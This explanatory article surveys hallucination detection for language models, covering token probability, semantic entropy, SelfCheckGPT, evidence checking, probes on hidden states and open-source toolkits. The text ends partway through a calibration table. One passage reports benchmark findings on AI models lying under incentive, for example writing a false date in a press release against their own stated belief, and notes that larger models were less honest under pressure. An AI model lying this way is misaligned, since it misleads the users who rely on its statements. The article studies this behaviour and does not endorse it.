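# Hallucination detection toolkits for language models and how they might build on concept probes

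## What hallucinations, detectors and probes are

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. The text is usually fluent even when it is inaccurate. A hallucination is content that a model presents as fact but that is false or unsupported by the source the model had to follow. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a customer damages because the airline's support chatbot had described a refund rule that did not exist. Some critics object that the word "hallucination" implies that software can perceive. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) agree that the metaphor needs care, but argue that its wide adoption reflects an important phenomenon.

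A detector scores a piece of model output by how likely it is to be hallucinated. Some detectors examine the text alone or compare it with outside evidence, while others use the numbers the model computes as it writes. Open-source toolkits package detectors as software that developers can run on their own models.

### One biography, two standards

Suppose a user asks a model for a short biography based on this source: "Marie Curie, born in Warsaw, was a physicist and chemist who shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics." The model writes: "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw. She married Pierre Curie in 1898. In 1911 she received the Nobel Prize in Chemistry." The birthplace is true and appears in the source. The wedding date is made up, since the Curies married in 1895. The 1911 prize is real, but the source does not mention it.

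| Claim | Factual correctness | Source faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Born in Warsaw | passes | passes |
| Married Pierre Curie in 1898 | fails | fails |
| Received the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1911 | passes | fails |

An answer fails factual correctness only if it contradicts known facts or contains a false specific claim. Source faithfulness is stricter, because an answer fails if any claim in it lacks support in a given text, even a true claim. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) expresses the two standards as formulas. Let R be the reference text and c a single claim in the answer. The answer fails source faithfulness if R ⊭ c for at least one c, meaning that R does not provide sufficient evidence for c. It fails factual correctness if, for at least one c, either R ⊨ ¬c, meaning that R contradicts c, or c is a false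 specific factual claim. Lack of support is a weaker condition than contradiction, and the text neither supports nor contradicts the claim about the 1911 prize.

One bad claim is enough to fail under either formula, so the biography fails both. If an editor corrects the wedding date to 1895, the biography passes factual correctness but still fails source faithfulness, because the source mentions neither the marriage nor the second prize. Which result matters depends on the task. A summary of a contract should add nothing to the contract, but an answer to a trivia question may add a true detail. Automatic methods for labelling answers often disagree about true details that the source doesn't mention.

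*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucination more narrowly, as output that is inconsistent with the model's training data or its input. In one of its examples, a model whose training data ended in September 2023 names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics, after the 2024 Paris games. *HalluLens* counts this as a factual error but not a hallucination, because the answer matches what the model learned. This definition distinguishes fabrication from outdated knowledge, but it also excludes falsehoods repeated from the training data, which misinform users just as much.

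### Errors, misconceptions and lies

The wrong wedding date could have had several causes, all covered by the word "error", and the text alone doesn't show which one produced it. The model may have had no reliable information and guessed a plausible year, since common ways of training and scoring models reward guessing over abstention (declining to answer). Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that an irrelevant detail such as the random seed changes them. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib might name the correct protein variant on one run and a neighbouring variant on the next.

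A misconception is a false claim that the model learned from its training data. If many web pages gave 1898 as the year of the wedding, the model would tend to repeat it. Sometimes the model can also supply the right answer but does not. In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) describe a question about a musician who recorded for Warner Bros. but did not play with the All-Stars. The model chose Eric Clapton, whom the second condition rules out, over Rod Stewart. They suggest that a strong association between Clapton and the record label outweighed the rest of the question.

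*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines lying as making a statement that differs from the model's belief, with the intent that the receiver accept it as true. A model's "belief" here is the answer it gives consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it towards a false one. Ren and colleagues ask the model a neutral question three times, then compare its answer with what it writes under a prompt that creates an incentive to mislead. Suppose the correct date is 1895. A model that answers 1895 to the neutral questions but writes 1898 in a press release because its instructions favour that date has lied by this test, whereas one that answers 1898 every time is only wrong. The intent to mislead is part of the scenario and isn't checked separately, so the test is better evidence of a contradiction between two answers than of deception.

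A good score for factual knowledge is poor evidence that a model will not lie. Ren and colleagues compared 27 models and found that those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest under pressure (−0.60).

Misconceptions cause a different difficulty, because many detectors rely on uncertainty. Such a detector may ask the model the same question several times and measure semantic entropy, which is how much the sampled answers vary in meaning. A model that is guessing a year tends to vary its answer, giving 1896, then 1898, then 1899. But if it has a misconception, it may assign the wrong year a high probability and repeat it in every sample, as it would a correct year. Farquhar and colleagues state that semantic entropy does not help when a model is systematically wrong, and Tong and colleagues consider comparison with outside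 evidence the most direct check for such errors.

How much this matters depends on the questions. Tong and colleagues attributed 47.6% of the errors on TriviaQA, a trivia dataset, to wrong knowledge, but only 7.2% of those on GSM8K, a dataset of school mathematics problems. Their rules for assigning causes differed between the datasets, so the comparison is rough. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied how consistently models repeat their errors. They called an error self-consistent if 15 further samples all had the same meaning as the model's original wrong answer. In two model families, errors that varied between samples became much rarer as models grew larger, while self-consistent errors held steady or increased slightly. Tan and colleagues suspect that misconceptions in the training data are one cause, but did not test this. Other causes are possible, since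 *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) documents models that hallucinate with high certainty on questions they can answer correctly.

### What a detector can score

A detector can score a whole answer, a claim, an entity or a token. Scoring the whole answer is the most widely studied setting, according to *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that compares detectors under common conditions. For the Curie biography, this gives one score, which would warn a reader without pointing to the wedding date. A claim is a single statement that can be true or false. Farquhar and colleagues divided biographies of 21 people into 150 claims to score each one separately.

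An entity is a name, date, place, citation or similar item, such as "1898". A token is the unit in which the model handles text, a word or piece of a word that is often three or four characters long. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) scores every token and then gives each entity the highest score among its tokens. It uses the highest score because the error may be in only part of the entity, such as the last two digits of the year in "born in 2002".

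Entities have clear boundaries in the text, so a detector can flag them while the model is still writing. Claims usually require a separate extraction step after the sentence is complete. However, checking only for fabricated entities can miss false relations between real ones. For example, "Pierre Curie was born in Warsaw" is false (he was born in Paris), although both the man and the city are real.

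### Levels of access

The choice of detector also depends on how much of the model its user can see. With black-box access, the user sees only the text. Grey-box access adds token probabilities, which show how strongly the model favoured each possible next token. White-box access adds the model's internal values, including the hidden states explained in the next part.

Probabilities alone don't always show whether a model is choosing between conflicting facts. Goldshtein, Grunbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities*, compare a model choosing between "big" and "small" with one choosing between "big" and "huge". The probabilities can be identical in both cases, although only "big" and "small" conflict. A detector that also receives the candidate words can tell the cases apart.

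Goldshtein and colleagues also note that frontier models do not provide hidden states. White-box methods therefore suit open-weight models, whose developers publish the files needed to run them. Li and colleagues compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets and found that richer access to a model raised the best achievable performance but did not reliably improve results.

### Hidden states and probes

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called a vector. The vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer updates it arithmetically, drawing on the vectors of earlier tokens. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into probabilities for the next token. The vector for a given token at a given layer is called a hidden state. The individual numbers in a hidden state rarely have an obvious meaning, but patterns across them can correspond to properties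 of the text.

A probe is a small classifier that predicts such a property from hidden states. The simplest kind, a linear probe, uses one formula:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

- h is the hidden state of one token at the chosen layer.
- w is a list of weights, one for each entry of h.
- w·h is the weighted sum: multiply each entry of h by its weight and add up the results.
- b is the bias, a single number that shifts the sum up or down.
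- sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) converts any number z into a value between 0 and 1.
- p is the resulting score.

Real hidden states have thousands of entries, but this example uses three. If h = (2, −1, 0.5), w = (0.8, 0.3, −0.4) and b = −0.5, the weighted sum is 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 1.1. Adding b gives 0.6, and the sigmoid of 0.6 is about 0.65.

To train the probe, the developer collects hidden states labelled, for instance, 1 for tokens in fabricated entities and 0 for tokens in supported ones. An algorithm then adjusts w and b until the scores match the labels as closely as possible, leaving the language model unchanged. The developer must also choose which layer to read. Obeso and colleagues usually read the one about 95% of the way through the stack, which is the 30th layer in a 32-layer model.

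The labels determine what the probe detects. A hallucination probe is trained directly on content labelled as hallucinated or supported. A concept probe learns to read one named concept, such as truth, uncertainty or the familiarity of an entity. For familiarity, the labels would mark which people or places the model has information about. The weights w then define a direction, a vector in the space of hidden states along which we can measure the concept's strength. Obeso and colleagues cite earlier work that found directions related to truth, and others that correspond to whether a model knows an entity. The entity directions influence whether the model tries to answer or abstains.

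A concept probe needs a further step to become a hallucination detector, such as a rule or a second classifier that combines several concept readings into a hallucination score. A familiarity probe alone would probably give Marie Curie a high reading and miss the false wedding date. An unfamiliar name, meanwhile, doesn't lead to a hallucination if the model abstains.

### Measuring a detector

Suppose that a detector scores five hallucinated items and ten supported ones, with these results:

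- hallucinated: 0.90, 0.80, 0.60, 0.38, 0.22
- supported: 0.70, 0.40, 0.35, 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15, 0.12, 0.10, 0.05

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the detector scores a random hallucinated item above a random supported one. Pairing each of the 5 hallucinated items in the lists with each of the 10 supported ones gives 50 pairs. In list order, the hallucinated items score higher than 10, 10, 9, 8 and 5 of the supported ones. That is 42 of the 50 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.84. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect detector would score 1.

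AUROC describes the ranking as a whole, but a working system has to flag items above some threshold. Recall at a 10% false positive rate is the share of hallucinations caught when one in ten supported items is wrongly flagged. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector wrongly flags one of the ten supported items, the one scored 0.70, and catches three of the five hallucinations, so the recall is 60%.

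These invented figures are close to real ones. On long factual answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, the linear hallucination probe of Obeso and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.85 and a recall of 59% at a 10% false positive rate. In a text with 10 hallucinated entities and 90 supported ones, a detector with these rates would catch about six hallucinations and raise nine false alarms. When hallucinations are rare, most of a detector's flags can be wrong even if its AUROC looks high.

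AUROC can also be used to measure how much worse detectors do on repeated errors. Tan and colleagues tested detectors on science questions answered by the same Llama model. Semantic entropy scored 0.88 when the wrong answers varied between samples and 0.46, slightly worse than guessing, when they were self-consistent. Much of that drop comes from how Tan and colleagues sorted the errors, since they used the same property that semantic entropy measures. A more informative result is that a probe on hidden states fell from 0.92 to 0.79, and to 0.73 on the self-consistent errors when it was trained on trivia questions instead. Hidden states evidently carry some information about repeated errors that repeated sampling can't provide, though less than they carry about errors that vary.

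## Detecting hallucinations from the model's outputs and from outside evidence

A developer can look for hallucinations without reading the model's hidden states. The methods that need the least computation reuse the token probabilities that the model already computes. Asking the model about its own answer adds one short request, while sampling more answers means generating a full answer each time. Checking against outside evidence usually takes the most resources, but it can expose errors that the model repeats every time.

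### Token probability and entropy

*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) uses two unfinished sentences to explain why low token probabilities may signal a hallucination. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model will probably give "footballer" a high probability, because its training data mentions him often. After "John Smith is a", it may spread the probability over many occupations and pick a wrong one.

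Two simple scores summarise a sentence of J tokens, where p_j is the probability of token j:

- average: −(1/J) Σ log p_j
- maximum: the largest value of −log p_j, which comes from the least likely token

Suppose a model writes "She married Pierre in 1898" and gives the five words, treated here as one token each, probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.3. The average negative log probability is 0.34 and the maximum is 1.20. The maximum comes from the year, but the four more probable words lower the average. Perplexity, another common score, is e raised to the power of the average, so it ranks sentences in the same order. Another score is the entropy of the candidate tokens at each position, −Σ p(w) log p(w), which is high when many candidates have similar probabilities.

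Manakul and colleagues tested these scores on 1,908 sentences from encyclopedia-style passages written by GPT-3. They measured the area under the precision–recall curve, on which random scoring gets 73 out of 100 because 73% of the sentences contained an error. The maximum reached 87.5 and the average 83.2. The scores worked poorly with probabilities from another model reading the same text, which users might try when they can't see the original model's probabilities. With LLaMA-30B's probabilities, the result for the average fell to 75.4, perhaps because models differ in which wording they assign high probability.

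Even the right model's probabilities reflect uncertainty about wording as well as facts. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, point out that a model may split its probability between "France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital" without any uncertainty about the fact. Longer answers also tend to have lower probabilities, because an answer's probability is the product of its token probabilities. Averaging over tokens corrects for this, although Kuhn and colleagues note that the correction has little theoretical justification.

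Results also vary between models. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) re-evaluated several detectors on three question-answering datasets, using labels from an LLM judge. Perplexity had a mean AUROC of 0.725 on answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 0.570 on answers from Mistral-7B, not far above guessing.

In *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) propose a Calibrated Entropy Score that needs only one answer. It combines the mean and maximum token entropy, using a reference distribution to put scores from different models and tasks on one scale. They describe the method as black-box, but it needs token probabilities, which makes it grey-box in the terms used here. Across eight question-answering benchmarks and ten models, they found no statistically significant difference between their score and methods that sample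 several answers. If other groups reproduce that result, there will be much less reason to generate extra samples.

Hallucination detectors need separate testing on models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off. In the 8-billion-parameter model, a high answer probability predicted a correct answer when reasoning was off and a wrong one when it was on. A developer who sets a probability threshold in one mode could therefore flag correct answers and miss wrong ones in the other.

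### Stated confidence and self-assessment

Users with black-box access can ask the model to state its confidence, for example "1898, 90% confident". These percentages are well calibrated if, for instance, about 90% of the answers labelled "90% confident" are correct. But the model generates the percentage as text, and nothing in the procedure ties it to how often the model is right. Kuhn and colleagues mention earlier work that trained a model to express its confidence in words, which requires labelled examples and additional training.

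Reasoning doesn't reliably fix this. Althoubi cites one study in which step-by-step reasoning raised confidence more for wrong answers than for right ones, and another in which models trained to reason became more overconfident the longer they reasoned.

P(True) prompts a model to judge whether a proposed answer is true and uses the probability of the token "True" as the score. The basic version needs one short request. Farquhar and colleagues tested a more elaborate version that first samples several answers. Its prompt starts with up to 20 examples with known outcomes, then lists the sampled answers, presents the most probable one and offers the options "(a) True" and "(b) False". Across 30 combinations of tasks and models, this version had a mean AUROC of 0.698, compared with 0.691 for the entropy of whole answers without grouping by meaning. It seemed to improve with model size, so these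 2024 results, from models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, may understate its current performance.

Models can greatly overestimate the accuracy of their own output. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, gave ChatGPT single claims from biographies it had written and asked "True or False?" without supplying evidence. ChatGPT labeled 90.1% of the claims true, but human annotators with access to Wikipedia found support for only 58.3%.

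### Semantic entropy

Kuhn and colleagues introduced semantic entropy so that a change of wording between sampled answers would not count as a change of answer. The method has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question. Farquhar and colleagues use ten, at temperature 1 (temperature controls how readily the model picks less likely tokens). They also generate one answer at temperature 0.1 and treat it as the model's main answer.
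2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, meaning that a reader could infer either from the other in the context of the question.
3. Let p be the share of answers in each group, and compute H = −Σ p log p over the groups.

Suppose the question is "When did Marie Curie marry Pierre Curie?" Six answers give 1895 in various wordings, three give 1898 and one gives 1896. The shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so

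H = −(0.6 log 0.6 + 0.3 log 0.3 + 0.1 log 0.1) ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats.

Entropy is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. If all ten answers give the same year, there is one group with p = 1, and H = 0. If all ten differ, H = log 10 ≈ 2.30, the maximum for ten samples. *HalluScan* (2026) divides H by this maximum to get a score between 0 and 1, which is 0.39 for the example.

This version, which needs only text, is called discrete semantic entropy. The standard version uses the total probability of the sequences in each group instead of the group's share of the answers. Kuhn and colleagues illustrate the standard version with three answers to a question about the capital of France: "Paris" (probability 0.5), "It's Paris" (0.4) and "London" (0.1). Treated as three separate answers, they have an entropy of 0.94. Grouping the first two gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and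 lowers the entropy to 0.33. Farquhar and colleagues found that the discrete version performed about as well as the standard one.

The grouping step relies on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither. Kuhn and colleagues used a relatively small classifier, DeBERTa-large, and checked 300 answers by hand. The classifier was right about 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA, another question-answering dataset. Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-3.5 instead, and Li and colleagues used a RoBERTa classifier in their benchmark because DeBERTa did not run in their software environment. Two tools can therefore produce different "semantic entropy" scores for the same answers.

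Mutual entailment can also be too strict. Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and it sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the method put the answers in separate groups and wrongly predicted a confabulation.

Generating the answers takes most of the computation. Ten answers form 45 pairs, but equivalent answers share a meaning, so each new answer only needs to be compared with one member of each existing group. In the Curie example, this takes 12 comparisons if the answers arrive group by group, and each comparison requires two entailment checks. A developer who can read hidden states may avoid the extra samples by training a probe to predict semantic entropy.

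In the 2024 tests, semantic entropy had a mean AUROC of 0.790, about nine points above P(True). *The Illusion of Progress* found that semantic entropy had a smaller advantage over perplexity on Llama-3.1-8B, 0.760 against 0.725, and that perplexity scored slightly higher (0.784 to 0.773) when the prompt included five example answers. On Mistral-7B, semantic entropy scored clearly higher in both settings. In the same evaluation, simple statistics of answer length often matched or beat more complex detectors, including semantic entropy. Developers should therefore compare any sampling method with perplexity and answer length, which take little compute, on the model they plan to use.

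Longer texts need extra steps, because two biographies of one person may include different facts without disagreeing. Farquhar and colleagues extracted individual claims from biographies by GPT-4 and had a language model write questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times. For each question, the researchers computed the entropy of these answers together with the original claim, then averaged it over all the claim's questions. This average beat both P(True) and a plain request to judge the claim on AUROC, but P(True) gave slightly better accuracy once the system had rejected the most doubtful 20% of the claims.

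*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) describes a shorter method. The model writes 25 alternative texts for the same prompt, and a classifier labels each one as entailing the claim, contradicting it or neither. The score is the entropy of the labels across the 25 texts. The score is zero whether all the texts support the claim or all contradict it, so it can't be used to tell those two cases apart.

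### SelfCheckGPT

SelfCheckGPT avoids this blind spot by comparing the samples with the answer the user received. Manakul and colleagues generate a main answer and 20 further samples, then score each sentence of the main answer by how badly the samples support it. They tested five ways of making the comparison:

- measuring the similarity between the sentence and the closest sentence in each sample
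- writing multiple-choice questions about the main answer and checking whether the samples lead to the same choices
- counting how often the words of the sentence occur across the samples
- using an entailment classifier to estimate whether each sample contradicts the sentence
- asking a language model whether each sample supports the sentence, with "yes" worth 0, "no" worth 1 and anything else 0.5

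The final score in the last two variants is the average over the samples. Semantic entropy describes the spread of answers to a question, so it is the same whichever answer the user sees. A SelfCheckGPT score depends on the main answer. The difference is visible in the Curie example, if we simplify the score to the share of samples that contradict the main answer:

| Ten samples | Main answer | Semantic entropy | Share contradicting the main answer |
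|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 1895, 3 × 1898, 1 × 1896 | 1895 (correct) | 0.90 | 0.4 |
| 6 × 1895, 3 × 1898, 1 × 1896 | 1898 (wrong) | 0.90 | 0.7 |
| 10 × 1895 | 1895 (correct) | 0 | 0 |
| 10 × 1898 | 1898 (wrong) | 0 | 0 |

On the GPT-3 passages, asking a language model worked best for finding sentences with errors, scoring 93.4 out of 100. The entailment classifier scored 92.5, and the best token-probability score reached 87.5. The gap between the language model and token probability was wider on a harder task, finding wholly wrong sentences in passages that were not entirely made up. On that task, the language model scored 53.2, the best token-probability score reached 38.9, and random scoring got 29.7. These figures come from a single 2022 model that wrote mostly about people and had a very high error rate of 73%.

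The best variant also takes the most computation. The passages had about eight sentences each, so comparing every sentence with 20 samples takes about 160 requests per passage, in addition to generating the samples. Manakul and colleagues suggest the entailment classifier as a practical alternative. Fewer samples may also be enough, since cutting them from 20 to 4 lowered the correlation with human ratings of whole passages only from 0.78 to 0.76.

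### When the model repeats the same wrong answer

Neither semantic entropy nor SelfCheckGPT can distinguish a repeated misconception from a repeated correct answer (last two rows of the table), and more samples would not help. In a 2024 University of Oxford article, Farquhar called confident and systematic failures the most dangerous kind.

Tan and colleagues, whose work on self-consistent errors appears in the previous section, ran the same comparison for other methods on four models and two datasets. The AUROC ranges were as follows:

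| Method | Errors that vary between samples | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True), basic version | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |

P(True) beat semantic entropy on self-consistent errors in seven of the eight comparisons. A model may repeat a false answer and still assign "True" a lower probability when asked whether that answer is true. P(True) is therefore a useful supplement to sampling, even though it does worse on errors that vary across samples.

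A second model can also help, because different models tend to repeat different errors. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated a wrong answer. Agreement between two models is therefore better evidence that an answer is correct than agreement between two samples from one model, although models may still share a popular misconception.

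Reasoning modes seem to make wrong answers more uniform. Althoubi had two Qwen3 models answer each problem eight times with reasoning on and eight times with it off. For each problem with at least two wrong answers, he computed the chance that two of them, drawn at random, are the same:

C = Σ n_a(n_a − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Here n is the number of wrong answers and n_a is the number of them that give answer a. If three of four wrong answers are "12" and the fourth is "15", C = (3 × 2 + 1 × 0) / (4 × 3) = 0.5.

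On 500 mathematics problems, reasoning raised the mean of C from 0.38 to 0.51 for the smaller model. On difficult four-option science questions, the mean rose from 0.65 to 0.77. It rose in all ten comparisons across models and datasets. The problems a model still gets wrong with reasoning may be harder, which could explain the increase, so Althoubi repeated the comparison using only problems on which both modes gave at least two wrong answers. The mean rose in all nine comparisons that had enough such problems.

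With reasoning, the share of problems on which fewer than half of the answers were correct also fell, from 37% to 14% on average. A detector that relies on disagreement would have fewer errors to find, but a larger share of those errors would look like correct answers. The tests covered mathematics and multiple-choice questions, so the size of the effect on free-text factual answers is unknown.

### Checking claims against evidence

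Evidence from outside the model can reveal the wrong wedding date however often the model repeats it. Min and colleagues developed FActScore for this purpose. It splits a text into atomic facts, short statements that each contain one piece of information, and reports the share that a chosen knowledge source supports:

f(y) = (number of atomic facts in y that source C supports) / (number of atomic facts in y)

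The Curie biography in the previous section scores 1/3 against the one-sentence source, which supports only the birthplace, and 2/3 against an encyclopedia that covers both her marriage and her second Nobel Prize. FActScore leaves out answers in which the model abstains, and it measures only precision, so a model can raise its score by writing less.

Min and colleagues first had human annotators correct a machine-made list of the claims in each biography and check every claim against Wikipedia, at a cost of about $4 per text. The biographies contained 26 to 41 claims on average. Among the systems tested, which date from early 2023, InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5%. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure.

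In the automated version of the procedure, one language model splits the text into claims, a retriever finds relevant Wikipedia passages, and another language model uses those passages to judge whether each claim is true.

SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, replaces the fixed knowledge source with Google search. Bang and colleagues consider it suited to checking answers against current information, but they prefer a fixed reference for their own benchmark to test whether a model departs from its training data.

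The SAFE paper also uses F1@K, a measure that accounts for how much a text covers. It combines precision with recall. Recall is the number of supported facts divided by K, the number of facts a reader would want, and is capped at 1. A text with 40 supported facts and 10 unsupported ones has a precision of 0.8. If K = 100, its recall is 0.4 and its F1@K is 2 × 0.8 × 0.4 / (0.8 + 0.4) ≈ 0.53.

### Where splitting, retrieval and judging fail

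When a program splits text into claims, a claim can lose the context needed to check it. For example, "She married in 1898" is impossible to check without knowing who "she" is. Some claims also depend on earlier ones. If a biography invents a film and then names its director, it is unclear whether the second claim should count as true or false. Min and colleagues' annotators labelled such claims irrelevant, along with those unrelated to the request, and the label applied to 14% of InstructGPT's output. FActScore gives every claim equal weight, so a made-up criminal conviction counts the same as a wrong middle name.

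Evidence for a claim may be on a page that nobody checked. One system wrote that Zamfir Arbore had worked for the newspaper *Românul*. An annotator marked the claim unsupported because Arbore's Wikipedia page did not mention it, but the newspaper's page did. Made-up details are also hard to check, because there may be no passage that contradicts them. Min and colleagues examined 30 claims by PerplexityAI that annotators had marked unsupported. For 23% of them, the annotator had to read a whole page and notice that the information was missing. A retriever that returns only a few passages can't show that a fact is absent from the rest.

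The judge can make mistakes even with the right passages. When ChatGPT was the judge, it erred mostly by accepting unsupported claims, which would be missed hallucinations in a detector. Some disputes have no correct answer. Of the 30 claims, 17% were subjective, and in one case Wikipedia had conflicting counts of the awards a film had won.

Min and colleagues report that their automated estimate comes within 2% of the human score, though which variant came closest depended on the model that had written the text. This result compares averages over many texts, in which opposite errors cancel. A judge that wrongly accepts five claims in a hundred and wrongly rejects five others gets the average exactly right. Random guessing would label half of the claims supported, which is only 7.5 percentage points from InstructGPT's human score of 42.5%. Flagging individual claims requires accuracy on each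 claim, and Min and colleagues acknowledge that their estimator is imperfect at that level.

### What evidence checking costs

Each claim needs its own retrieval and judgement, so longer texts cost more to check. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) found that SAFE cost $0.49 and took 28.7 minutes per response, with five searches for each fact. SAFE's verdicts agreed with a majority of human annotators 84.5% of the time. Checking 10,000 responses would cost about $4,900, and SAFE is too slow for live chat.

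The same study proposes a cheaper method, BAFE, which runs one search per fact and uses Google only when Wikipedia isn't enough. BAFE agreed with the annotators 89.3% of the time. The study was evaluating its own method, but its explanation for the result is plausible. SAFE's searches returned many duplicates, and the study suggests that the extra text can distract the judge.

*FactAlign* (2024) also replaced SAFE's Google search with Wikipedia to save money. Its counts of supported facts per response correlated strongly with those from the original SAFE (0.93), but the correlation was weaker for unsupported facts, which are the likely hallucinations (0.82). The switch would probably affect results more for subjects that Wikipedia covers badly.

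### Comparing an answer with a supplied document

In many applications the developer already has the evidence, such as a contract the user wants summarized or passages that a search system gave the model before it answered. The developer can then skip searching for evidence and test source faithfulness directly with an entailment classifier. The document is the premise and each sentence or claim in the output is the hypothesis. The classifier outputs probabilities for entailment, contradiction and neutral, where neutral means that the document neither establishes nor contradicts the hypothesis.

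A detector for source faithfulness should flag both contradicted and neutral claims. This affects which formula is suitable. SelfCheckGPT's entailment variant ignores the neutral class and computes

contradiction score = e^(z_c) / (e^(z_e) + e^(z_c))

where z_e and z_c are the classifier's raw outputs for entailment and contradiction. Take the claim that Curie received the 1911 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, which the one-sentence source doesn't mention. Suppose the raw outputs are −1 for entailment, 4 for neutral and −1 for contradiction. The classifier gives neutral a probability of about 0.99, but the contradiction score is only 0.5, the same as for a claim that it considers equally likely to be supported or contradicted. Using 1 minus the probability of entailment gives about 0.99 and correctly flags the claim as unsupported.

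Manakul and colleagues tested the benefit of a reference text by repeating their experiment with the opening paragraph of the person's Wikipedia article in place of the 20 samples. They kept the same passages, labels and comparison methods:

| Comparison method | Evidence | Finding wholly wrong sentences | Correlation with human passage ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment classifier | 20 samples | 45.2 | 0.74 |
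| Entailment classifier | Wikipedia paragraph | 48.1 | 0.79 |
| Language model | 20 samples | 53.2 | 0.78 |
| Language model | Wikipedia paragraph | 65.3 | 0.86 |

The third column again uses the area under the precision–recall curve and excludes passages that were entirely made up. One relevant paragraph was more useful than 20 samples and required one comparison per sentence instead of 20. It improved the language model's results more than the classifier's. But GPT-3 was not given the paragraph when it wrote the passages, so the experiment measures fact-checking against a reference, not how well these methods detect errors when a model misreads a document it was given.

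Contracts and collections of search results are also much longer than one paragraph. If the document exceeds the classifier's input limit, the developer has to split it and select the relevant parts, which brings back retrieval errors. A claim that combines facts from two distant clauses may then appear unsupported because no single part entails it.

Answers with citations still need this check. In Min and colleagues' sample from PerplexityAI, 36.0% of the supported sentences had a citation, as did 37.6% of the unsupported ones.

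## What the existing toolkits offer and how to choose a method

Several open-source Python libraries package these methods, so a developer can often try a detector with a few lines of code. TruthTorchLM has over 30 methods, ranging from token probability to Google search (Yaldiz, Bakman and colleagues, 2025). LM-Polygraph includes many uncertainty methods and a benchmark for comparing them (*Uncertainty Estimation Toolkit for Transformer Language Models*). UQLM, from the American health company CVS Health, also measures uncertainty and can add verdicts from LLM judges (*Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*). According to Yaldiz and colleagues, whose library competes with it, Guardrails mainly checks output against supporting documents.

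Two smaller projects deal only with probes. Obeso and colleagues released the code for their hallucination probes as hallucination_probes, and Kwieciński's *Feature probes* extends that work.

| Toolkit | What a developer can do with it | Models | Hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthTorchLM | score answers and claims, calibrate and compare methods | open-weight models and APIs | some methods read them |
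| LM-Polygraph | score uncertainty, run benchmarks | open-weight models and APIs | some methods read them |
| UQLM | score uncertainty, combine scores, remove doubtful claims | any chat model that works with the LangChain library | no documented method reads them |
| hallucination_probes | label entities, train probes, show scores during generation | open-weight models | all probes read them |
| feature-probes | train probes for hallucinated entities | tested on Llama 3.1 8B and Apertus 8B | all probes read them |

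### How TruthTorchLM works

Every detector in TruthTorchLM is a Python class that inherits from `TruthMethod`. The class must provide a `forward` function that receives information about a finished answer, such as its tokens and the model that wrote them, and returns a single number that Yaldiz and colleagues call the truth value. A high truth value means that the answer is probably true, the opposite of a high hallucination score. To add a detector, developers only have to write its `forward` function, and the library can then run, calibrate and test it.

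The function `generate_with_truth_value` takes a conversation and a list of detectors, generates the model's next answer, and returns it with one score per detector. It works with open-weight models on the developer's own computers and with commercial models, which it reaches through an adapter called LiteLLM. The detectors run after the answer is complete, so the function can't warn a user while the model is still generating the answer.

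Raw scores from different detectors are hard to compare. A stated confidence lies between 0 and 1, while an average log probability can be any negative number. TruthTorchLM can convert both to a range from 0 to 1, for example with isotonic regression, which uses labelled answers to fit a curve that never falls as the raw score rises. Suppose five answers have these raw scores:

| Raw score | −2.0 | −1.5 | −1.2 | −0.4 | −0.1 |
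|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (1) or wrong (0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Calibrated score | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

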